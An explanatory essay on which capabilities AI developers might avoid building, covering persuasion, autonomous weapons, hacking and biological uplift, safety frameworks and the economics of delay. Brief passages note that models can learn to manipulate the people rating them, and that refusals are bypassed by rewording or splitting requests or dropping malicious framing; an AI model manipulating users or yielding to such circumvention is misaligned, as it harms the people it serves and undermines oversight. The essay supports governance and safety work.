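# Which Capabilities AI Developers Should Avoid Building: Rules for Persuasion, Weapons and Dual-Use Automation

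## What it means to avoid building a capability

A capability-avoidance rule is an AI developer's commitment not to build, train for or strengthen a stated capability, either absolutely or until stated conditions are met. A capability is anything a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so, even if it doesn't do so by default. A promise never to develop a weapon that selects its own targets is an absolute rule, while a promise not to train a better hacking model until the company's computers are secure against thieves is a conditional one. Both differ from ordinary terms of service, which restrict how customers use a model that already has the capability.

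These rules are harder to follow than they sound, because most of the abilities they cover are not separate parts that an engineer can leave out.

### Where a model's abilities come from

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn their abilities from examples rather than having them programmed by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, divides their development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text, images and other data. The model then learns from this data during pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

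Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the model's skills and behaviour. Developers may train the model further on examples from one domain, such as radiological images, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding", which is code that lets the model plan over many steps and act on a computer. ChatGPT, for example, is the product that OpenAI built around GPT-5 and several other models.

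A model can gain abilities at any of these stages. Developers seek some of them on purpose, as when they reward a model for code that runs, but others are unintended. A model trained on much of the public internet has learned from chemistry lectures, phishing emails and campaign speeches. Skills learned for one purpose carry over to related ones, so a system that writes working code can also help to write malware. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up.

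A model can become more persuasive through added scale or through deliberate training. One study suggests that each tenfold increase in training compute makes a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive, even if no one intends it. Other experiments trained models directly on whether they convinced users, which made them more persuasive still. A developer can therefore keep a promise not to train for persuasion fairly easily, by leaving out the reward for convincing people, but its next, larger model will probably still be somewhat more persuasive.

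### Capability, tendency and use

Debates about dangerous AI often run together three facts about a model, and propaganda is a convenient case for pulling them apart.

A model that can write effective propaganda when someone prompts it skilfully has a capability, and current models have this one. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, listed by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written propaganda raised readers' agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans. A model that slants its answers without being asked has a tendency. This can arise by accident, because training on human feedback may reward answers that manipulate the person giving the feedback. A customer who orders ten thousand slanted posts and publishes them is putting the capability to use. Investigators have documented such attempts, but there is little evidence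 so far that they are widespread or effective. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as "AI-generated".

A harmful capability, a tendency to use it, and malicious customers can each be present without the others. A model may be able to do something harmful but have no tendency to do it, which is what most developers aim for when they train a model to refuse. A model with a tendency to mislead people may do so even if none of its customers are malicious.

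Tendency, use and capability also call for different tests. A tester finds a tendency by watching what the model does in ordinary conversation, and a company finds use by looking through its user accounts. Finding a capability requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tooling or further training to find out the most a model can do. Without elicitation, a tester can't tell a refusal from an inability. For example, a model that declines a request but complies with a reworded version had the capability both times.

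A capability also need not add much harm. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In the propaganda experiment, human writers did about as well as the model, so any uplift for a propagandist must come from lower price or greater volume. Even that gain may be modest, since distributing a text often costs more than writing it. Someone who drafts an avoidance rule has to decide whether it should apply whenever a model can do the task, or only when the model changes who else can do it.

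### Where a developer can refuse

A developer can decide against a capability when it chooses research projects, selects data and training tasks, builds a specialised version or product, releases a model, or accepts a customer. Earlier refusals remove more of the capability, but they are less precise, and the developer knows less about what it is giving up.

Refusing at the research stage means, for example, not starting a project on how to make a chatbot more convincing. A lab can also choose safer research instead. AI Impacts' *Affordances for AI labs* (2023), a list of strategically relevant actions compiled mainly by Zach Stein-Perlman, includes pursuing weak AI for one specific task, largely separate from progress on risky systems. A lab gives up little by refusing this early, because no one relies on the capability yet. But it must guess where a line of research will lead, and emergent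 capabilities make those guesses unreliable.

A lab that decides to train a general model can still choose what to train it on. Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data so that the model does not learn from it. How much to remove depends on what the model is for. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a list of governance practices, contrasts a model that completes everyday emails, which probably does not need knowledge of how to launch a cyberattack, with a model for security researchers, which might. For image generators, Bengio and colleagues describe filtering out sexual content as an emerging and effective way to make non-consensual intimate pictures harder to produce. A developer can also choose not to train the model on certain tasks or reward it for doing them. If the developer notices an unwanted capability after training, it can try unlearning, which means changing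 the trained model so that it loses or suppresses chosen knowledge or skills.

A general model may have a diffuse ability that becomes dangerous only when someone develops it with further training, special tools and a purpose-built interface. A company can keep the general model and decline to make a version for break-ins or political canvassing. The general model still has the underlying ability, and others may be able to develop it. Some researchers have used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation works even when the stronger model's owner keeps its inner workings private.

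A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff, offer access through a service it controls and monitors, or publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, and the people who hold them can remove safeguards and use the model unmonitored. Withholding a model from the public avoids these problems, but the capability still exists inside the company, where outsiders can see little of how staff use it.

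Last, a developer can refuse a customer. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon-led project, after 3,100 employees signed a letter against it. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers vow not to develop AI-controlled weapons*, Google was lending its TensorFlow programming kits to improve the performance of military drones. Google's 2018 AI principles came from the same dispute. The decision ended the company's help once the contract ran out in 2019, but it did not reduce any software's ability to analyse drone footage.

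The same limit applies to every use restriction, meaning a rule about what customers may do with a model that already has the capability. A developer that writes "no propaganda" into its terms of service changes what honest customers do and gains a reason to close the accounts of those who break the rule, but the model can still write as much propaganda as before. Filters and refusal training help, and Bengio and colleagues find that such safeguards have become harder to attack. Users can still sometimes get around them by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. A use restriction is also easy to repeal because the company only has to edit a document, whereas a developer that filtered its training data would have to train again to add the missing skill.

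Companies often prefer to restrict how a capability is used rather than avoid building it, and they have a good reason. Many of the worrying capabilities are dual-use, meaning the same skill or knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A use restriction can, at least on paper, allow a vaccine researcher to use the capability while prohibiting a poisoner from doing so, whereas a rule against building it denies it to both.

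### Persuasion, warfare and dual-use automation

Proposals for avoidance concentrate on three fields, and the rules look different in each.

In the field of persuasion, the trouble begins with saying what is wrong. Changing someone's mind with true and relevant reasons is what a good teacher does. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, and researchers disagree about how to tell one from the other in practice. A chatbot that talks a patient into taking her medicine and a chatbot that talks a pensioner into a fraudulent investment may well draw on the same skill. (Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, published early advice to developers on the subject in 2021.)

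An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) gives a similar definition, a weapon that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making or authorising the decision. Most military AI falls outside both definitions. A person still makes the decision, at least formally, when software sorts surveillance footage, plans supply routes or proposes targets for an officer to approve. A developer has to decide whether its rule covers only the weapon or also the supporting work.

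Dual-use automation here means systems that do skilled technical work with both helpful and harmful applications. The main examples are hacking, biological design and AI research. A program that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them, and AI systems were already good at finding flaws in 2025. In one leading competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. In biology, several developers added safeguards to the models they released that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. AI research differs from the other two because its immediate product is only more AI. But a system that speeds up AI research may also speed up the development of every other capability on the list, along with the work on making AI safe.

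### From Asilomar to safety frameworks

The idea that AI researchers should bind themselves in advance took public form in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with threats from powerful technologies, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California. The institute had asked participants beforehand how AI development should proceed and turned their replies into draft principles. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reports that a principle reached the final list only if 90 percent of the scientists agreed on it, which left 23 principles. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's summary of them includes the need for global standards to prevent an AI arms race. A threshold that high tends to favour broad aims, and signing the list did not commit any company to avoid building a particular system.

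In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support others in doing so. Their moral reason was that machines should not make life-taking decisions for which other people, or nobody, will be culpable. They also argued that these weapons would remove the risk, difficulty and traceability of killing, and that a single group could set off an arms race that no international institution was equipped to manage. They asked governments to pass laws against these weapons and promised to keep to the pledge in the absence of such laws. The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July, listing over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories, including Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

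Because the pledge covers development, it is an avoidance rule and not just a restriction on use. But its reach is narrow. Apple, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon did not sign, although some employees of the last three did. ITPro doubted that the pledge would have ruled out Google's work on Project Maven, since the pledge covers only a machine's decision to kill. General-purpose models widen this gap, because a company that trains a model to recognise people in video has arguably kept its word, even though a weapons maker could use the same capability.

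Later lists of actions for AI labs covered dangerous systems in general instead of a single forbidden kind. The AI Impacts list of January 2023 includes coordination among labs to avoid risky systems. *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list from July of the same year, has an entry on coordinating not to train or deploy dangerous AI, which mostly contains work on model evaluations and safety standards. This was a considerable change, because someone has to test a general model to find out whether it is dangerous, while anyone can recognise a killer robot from its description.

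Frontier safety frameworks grew out of that approach. They are published documents in which developers make if-then commitments about dangerous capabilities. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers new safeguards or a halt, and then tests its models against it. For instance, a framework might provide that if a model gives novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain protections are working. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. The commitments remain largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some risk-management practices into legal duties. Only commitments to stop training when a model crosses a threshold are avoidance rules in the sense used here. A commitment to add security and filters still allows the company to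 build the capability.

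## Reasons to refrain, and the objections

A company that relies on security and filters keeps the capability and whatever good it does. Anyone who wants the company not to build it has to show what refraining achieves that safeguards don't. There are four arguments for refraining. Some, if sound, would justify never building a capability, while others would only justify building it later.

### Nobody can steal what does not exist

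The simplest argument for refraining has two premises. Thieves, leakers and malicious customers can only exploit a capability that a model has, which is nearly self-evident, and every method of containing a capability sometimes fails. If both are true, declining to build the capability removes a risk that containment can only reduce.

Containment does fail. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without malicious framing. Open-weight models are close to the worst case, since users can also remove the refusals and run the models unmonitored. But a thief who copies a closed model's parameters can do the same.

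The case for refraining is weak where it assumes that a developer can keep a dangerous ability out of a model. The generality objection holds that improving a model's general skills also improves its dangerous ones, whether the developer wants them or not. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ranked the model's results among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since testing began. Anthropic could have kept a promise never to train for hacking and still have produced this model.

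Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may be a second case, but the evidence is weaker. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. However, the company may have been partly aiming for this gain and been surprised only by its speed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs are fine-tuning their open-weight models to be better at hacking.

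GLM-5.3 also provides part of the reply. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every gain came from post-training, where a developer picks the tasks and can stop between rounds to test. Z.ai reports that the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. A company with a rule about measured ability could have stopped partway, but it would have lost some of the gain in ordinary programming skill, since Z.ai reports a 50% improvement on its in-house coding benchmark from the same training. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether Z.ai could have had most of the coding gain without most of the attack skill.

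So the generality objection seriously weakens promises of the form "we will not train for X". A promise of the form "we will stop if tests find X" withstands the objection, but keeping it may also mean giving up useful skills that nobody objects to.

### Harms that nobody can undo

If nobody yet knows how dangerous a capability is, a developer has a reason to wait until someone knows more. Waiting usually only delays the capability, while building it can't always be undone.

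Building a dangerous capability may be hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Barnett notes that a company can delete a trained model but cannot reliably prove to others that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already spreads many copies and saved versions across many chips. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so control becomes much harder once training ends.

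Barnett is writing about models that could cause a catastrophe, or that could help to build or become such a model, so his argument doesn't apply to every worrying capability. Irreversibility is a strong reason not to build a system that could design a pathogen, and not to publish the parameters of almost anything dangerous. It adds little to the case against a hosted sales chatbot, because a company that finds the chatbot manipulating pensioners can switch it off and stop most of the harm.

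Waiting causes permanent losses too, as when a patient dies before a delayed medicine arrives. The argument for waiting holds only if the harm it would prevent is irreversible and much larger than these losses.

Another worry is that if careful developers refuse even to study the capability, it may first appear in a model from a company that doesn't test, before anyone has measured it or practised a response. Barnett's own account gives this worry some support. He points out that nobody knows what abilities a system will have before training, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early, but a lab could take the same facts as a reason to study the capability now, while the models that have it are still weak.

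But measuring an ability is different from strengthening it. A developer can use elicitation on models it already has to learn a good deal about what is coming, without building a product or releasing anything. However, thorough elicitation can involve further training, in which case the testers briefly create the model that the rule forbids, and nobody outside can verify that they deleted it. A rule can allow for this with a narrow exception for a small team on secure machines. The worry about surprise is a good reason to include that exception, but not to build the capability into a product.

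### Time for defences

Defenders often adapt more slowly than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. If the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, and a developer can influence that order, it should delay the dangerous technology and speed up the protective one.

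This is differential technology development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in his paper *Existential Risks* (2002) and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned it into a general approach to governing innovation. Their forum summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, says that only a limited community had discussed the idea until then. Sandberg, one of the coauthors, later described the principle in *Differential Technology Development* as changing when technologies arrive to make use of the ways some reduce the risk of others.

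Sandberg's best example is a hypothetical history in which vaccines came before long-range sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why they had to come later, and argues that vaccines would have prevented the massive pandemics that struck the New World. Both technologies would still have been developed, only in a different order.

Protective technologies include safety technologies, which modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which make it unnecessary. A developer can therefore practise differential development by spending more on protective technologies, without refusing to build anything. Refusal belongs to the other half of the approach, slowing down risky technologies. Sandberg thinks that speeding up protective ones deserves more investigation, largely because attempts to ban technologies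 have a mixed record.

Sandbrink and colleagues make only modest claims about how often this will work. It requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to change its timing, both of which they find "sometimes viable". Foresight about AI is unreliable, as the surprises over its hacking ability suggest.

A deeper objection is that defenders may need the dangerous capability. If only the new model can find certain flaws in a hospital's software, then holding it back for a year delays the repairs by a year too, and the hospital is no safer at the end. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, faced this problem in practice. The Next Web reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks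 the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities at all.

Developers can answer by giving defenders access first. Anthropic gave Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, along with $100 million in usage credits, so they could find and repair flaws before such a model became widely available. AISI likewise describes the period before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare. This is sensible, but it means abandoning avoidance, because someone has to build the model before defenders can use it. It supports a conditional rule, under which developers build the capability only once they can restrict access to people who will use it for protection.

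An outright delay makes more sense where the defence doesn't depend on the capability. A hospital can install existing security updates, keep offline backups and replace obsolete machines without any frontier model. The delay helps only if the hospital uses the time to do these things, because otherwise the same attack will work just as well later.

### Answering for what one optimises

A larger model may become more persuasive even if its developer doesn't intend it to, but rewarding a model for changing users' minds is the developer's choice. People usually hold an agent more responsible for effects it intends than for side effects, and a company that writes a training objective intends whatever the objective rewards. A company should therefore not optimise for an ability whose foreseeable uses it couldn't defend.

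This argument is narrower than the others because it covers only deliberate training, not skills that emerge as models are scaled up. But it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Someone who sells a stolen car is responsible for the sale even if another dealer would have sold it.

Expert opinion gives some support to the case for refraining. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public most vulnerable. But they were not asked whether anyone has a duty to refrain, and a developer could meet a responsibility to address risks by using good safeguards.

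One objection is that the executives of a private company, whom nobody elected, should not decide which tools a society gets. They may mistake bad publicity for public danger, or refuse something that a government thinks it needs for defence. A conflict of this second kind, over military use, has already reached the courts.

But a company's decision to build a capability is just as private as a decision to refuse. Refusing also leaves more for the public to decide. A legislature can still pay someone else to build a capability that one company declined to build, but it can't recall a published open-weight model that has the capability.

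This objection is also hard to combine with the claim that rivals will build the capability anyway. One company's refusal decides the matter for society only if rivals won't build the capability either, because otherwise it will exist regardless. The complaint about private power is most serious for a company so far ahead that its refusal binds everyone for years. Such a company should at least publish its reasons and accept that a law can overrule it.

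### If rivals build it anyway

The replacement objection is that refusing is pointless because someone else will build the same thing. It would weaken every argument above except the one about responsibility. Its broadest form is what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. As Sandberg presents it, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

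The conjecture, however, concerns the whole span of history, so it would be equally true if Babbage's machine had taken two years instead of about 170. A developer deciding what to train this year needs to know how soon other developers will build the same capability, and the conjecture gives no timeline.

None of the past bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective. They tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one body could decide on the ban and enforce it. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply out of sight and had strong incentives to do so. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code is so portable. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has been much more successful, and interest in such weapons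 appears low. On Barnett's figures, an AI model resembles a nuclear facility during training and encryption software afterwards, and the incentives to build it are strong throughout.

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how fast others catch up, since anyone can have a capability once such a model has it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of ability, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

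Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by people who run a benchmark called WeirdML, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearer eight months. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers their scores.

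AISI reported in July 2026 that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In separate tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, a lag of four months, and with one from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months.

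It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its figures show a narrowing. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. The two groups use different tests, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview.

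Closed rivals catch up faster. Epoch AI lists the models that have set new records on its general index since September 2024. Based on release dates up to April 2026 in that list and in Epoch's May 2026 data, the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Stays ranged from two weeks to about fifteen, and the treatment of near-ties could move the median by a week or two.

These figures don't measure the delay that a refusal would cause, which depends on how much rivals rely on the company that abstains. Suppose one of several equally strong companies abstains and another builds the capability seven weeks later. The open-weight version may then arrive on almost the same date as it would have anyway. But if rivals were following the company that abstains, by training on its outputs or learning from its success that the capability was possible, its refusal could slow them by more than the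 usual lag. Four months is a fair guess for a leader that others imitate, but probably too high for one of several equally strong companies.

Rivals sometimes hold back as well. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the release of the model's parameters while it completed safety work. In August, according to Axios, Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. The restraint didn't last long, as Epoch was ranking GLM-5.3 among open-weight models by mid-October.

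### What a delay is worth

Even a short delay can be worthwhile if it shortens the time people are exposed to a danger. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real capability's risk.

Suppose that a capability, once widespread, brings a 2% chance each year of a particular disaster. Delaying its spread by four months lowers the total risk by about 0.67 percentage points (2 × 4/12). If rivals also refuse to build it, perhaps through a shared standard, and the delay grows to 12 months, the reduction is about 2 points.

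For comparison, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave an average 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. Spread evenly, that is a little under 5% a year for all such capabilities together, so 2% for a single one is on the high side. The survey team treats its figures as a summary of beliefs, not measured frequencies.

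The benefits lost while waiting count against the delay. The table shows the outcome for capabilities that would have produced $1 billion or $3 billion of benefits a year, if the disaster costs $100 billion, the survey's threshold for catastrophic financial losses.

| Delay | Probability avoided | Expected loss avoided | Net value if benefits are $1 billion a year | Net value if benefits are $3 billion a year |
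|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.27 points | $0.27 billion | +$0.13 billion | −$0.13 billion |
| 4 months | 0.67 points | $0.67 billion | +$0.33 billion | −$0.33 billion |
| 12 months | 2 points | $2 billion | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |

If *D* is the delay in years, *p* the yearly chance of the disaster, *H* its cost and *B* the yearly benefit, the net value of refusing is *D* × (*pH* − *B*). The length of the delay changes the size of this value but not its sign. Refusing is worthwhile when *pH* is larger than *B*, which here means when the benefits are below $2 billion a year. A disaster ten times as costly would raise that limit to $20 billion. In this simple model, fast rivals make a refusal matter less by shortening the delay, but they don't make it harmful.

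Real cases can differ from the model in ways that reverse the result. Defenders might use a four-month delay to lower the yearly chance from 2% to 1.8% for the following five years. That avoids a further percentage point of risk, worth $1 billion, which is more than the delay itself achieved and enough to turn the $3 billion case from a loss into a gain. But the refusal might give the lead to a careless rival whose version raises the yearly chance to 2.2% for five years. That adds a percentage point of risk and turns the $1 billion case into a loss. This is the strongest form of the replacement objection, because the refusal makes the world more dangerous.

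A safer substitute lowers *B*, because customers who can get most of what they want from a narrower product lose little by waiting. The model also assumes that the dangerous period ends on a date the delay doesn't change, such as when hospitals finish replacing their old machines. If people can learn to defend themselves only through experience with the capability, a four-month delay makes the whole period start and end four months later and prevents almost none of the harm.

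This calculation requires estimates of the yearly chance of harm, its severity, the benefits, and whether defenders or careless rivals would gain more from the wait, all of which are uncertain. The lag between developers is much better measured, but it mostly determines how much a refusal matters and is little help in judging whether the refusal does good.

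## Choosing the capabilities and wording the rules

A developer rarely has good estimates of how likely a disaster is or what a delay would cost, but it still has to decide which capabilities need a rule and what the rule should say. It can get a long way by answering six questions in order:

1. What is the harm, and who would cause it?
2. Which capability makes the difference to that person or group?
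3. Can the developer refuse that capability without losing general ability?
4. Which legitimate and defensive uses would a refusal give up?
5. Who else has the capability, or soon will?
6. Could anyone detect a breach?

The order of the questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can say which capability makes the difference without knowing to whom, or what would be lost by a refusal without knowing how much of the model it would affect. Together, the answers also suggest what form a rule should take.

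### Working through the questions

A usable description of a harm includes an actor and something that actor can't do now. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague because it leaves out what they can't do now. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) considers a more specific possibility, that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that far more people could make them.

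The capabilities an actor needs to cause harm may depend on who the actor is. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger costly protections. One is the ability to advise a non-expert on making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and another is the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons. A model that explains standard laboratory technique might give the non-expert enough help but add nothing to what the state's scientists already know.

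The description should also account for how people will respond to the threat. Karnofsky's example is fraud, where early losses might lead banks to spend more on detection, which would limit the total damage. He looks for threats that, even after such responses, have a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. A developer can choose a lower threshold, but should set it before looking at a particular model.

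A rule should name the capability that the actor is missing. A developer can also look for smaller abilities that a model needs before it can have the dangerous one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests using these to make existing thresholds more practical. Listing forbidden outputs works less well. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) points out that a ban on instructions for making controlled substances would need an entry for every type of output, wording and context, and that people tend to add entries only after something has gone wrong.

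A rule that names a capability exactly can also miss the danger it is meant to prevent. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For example, a rule could set the limit at a score of 80% on a hacking benchmark, but a harmless model might reach that score and a dangerous one might not.

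Karnofsky's partial answer is to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For a biological weapon, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of equal difficulty. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly run easier tests that any model able to pass the limit eval could also pass. A model that fails an easier test probably lacks the capability. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show this, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably act as if the danger is real.

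A developer can more easily leave out a capability on its own when it needs something that engineers add on purpose, such as a special reward, a specialised dataset or a purpose-built module, than when it comes with a skill that everybody wants. Developers can get some evidence of which case applies by comparing versions of a model before and after a round of training. If attack skill and ordinary programming skill keep rising together, leaving out one dataset probably won't separate them, and a strict rule would limit the whole model.

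Nearly every capability has some legitimate use, so a more useful question is whether the users need this capability or a narrower product would do. Karnofsky's principle is that the expected damage protections prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delayed benefits, which he calls a high bar. Defensive uses need separate attention because they reduce the harm itself. Who the defenders are also matters, because a developer can vet 40 large software companies and give them early access but can't do that for every small business with an old server.

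Refusing to build a capability achieves less if rivals already have it, although the developer remains responsible for what it trains. The developer should check who has the capability in a form that a harmful actor could use. A rival's launch-day claims are weak evidence that such an actor could use it, and so is a strong model that the rival keeps on its own machines.

Finally, only the company's own staff may be able to see a breach. A forbidden training reward leaves traces in code and logs that outsiders never see, while anyone with sufficient access to a model can test its capabilities. In the same 25 interviews, one researcher at a frontier lab called verifying compliance "a nightmare", and some others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed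 limits. But a developer can do both, and a rule is hard to trust without some reporting. Even an unverifiable rule has some value, because conscientious staff will follow it, but it gives rivals little reason to hold back in return.

### How two published tests compare

Karnofsky observed in 2024 that companies had published their tripwires without explaining how they had chosen them. OpenAI gave an explicit test the following April, in version 2 of its frontier safety framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company puts a capability in a "tracked category", which means that it measures the capability and prepares safeguards, if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

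- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the capability to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of actor using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
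- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it.

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This is an awkward result of requiring measurability, since a developer can leave a grave danger off its main list because it can't test for it. (OpenAI also removed persuasion, which it said did not fit the criteria.)

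Comparing models with the tools of 2021 helps OpenAI notice dangers that build up gradually. If it compared each model with whatever its rivals had released last month, no release would seem to add much, and the industry could reach a dangerous level in small steps. OpenAI does consider rivals later, when it decides on safeguards. If another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the other company.

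A red line has to be usable by people outside the company. *AI red lines*, written in March 2025 by members of a World Economic Forum council on AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes three characteristics for such lines. Clarity means the prohibited behaviour is well-defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation would be severely harmful and clearly offend social norms. Universality means the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

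The council members also listed nine possible red lines and conceded that some don't meet their own standard. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction isn't clear enough, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Bans on defamation and discrimination are hard to make universal, because the law differs between countries. Few red lines have wider support than the one on weapons of mass destruction, so the three characteristics are probably better for improving a draft rule than for rejecting it.

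The table sets the six questions beside these tests and Karnofsky's criteria.

| Question | OpenAI | Karnofsky | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and actor | Plausible, severe, instantaneous or irremediable | Plausible threat with very high damage potential | Obvious unacceptability |
| Capability that makes the difference | Measurable | Description precise enough to design a limit eval | Clarity |
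| Refusal without losing general ability | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion |
| Legitimate and defensive uses | No criterion | Lost benefits count as a cost | Only through social norms |
| Who else has it | Net new | Risk beyond what society already faces | No criterion |
| Detecting a breach | Measurable, by the company's own tests | Left for other work | Clarity |

None of the three tests covers whether a developer can refuse the capability separately, because they serve other purposes. OpenAI and Karnofsky are deciding which capabilities need safeguards, and OpenAI writes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The World Economic Forum group focuses mostly on what AI systems do rather than what they could do.

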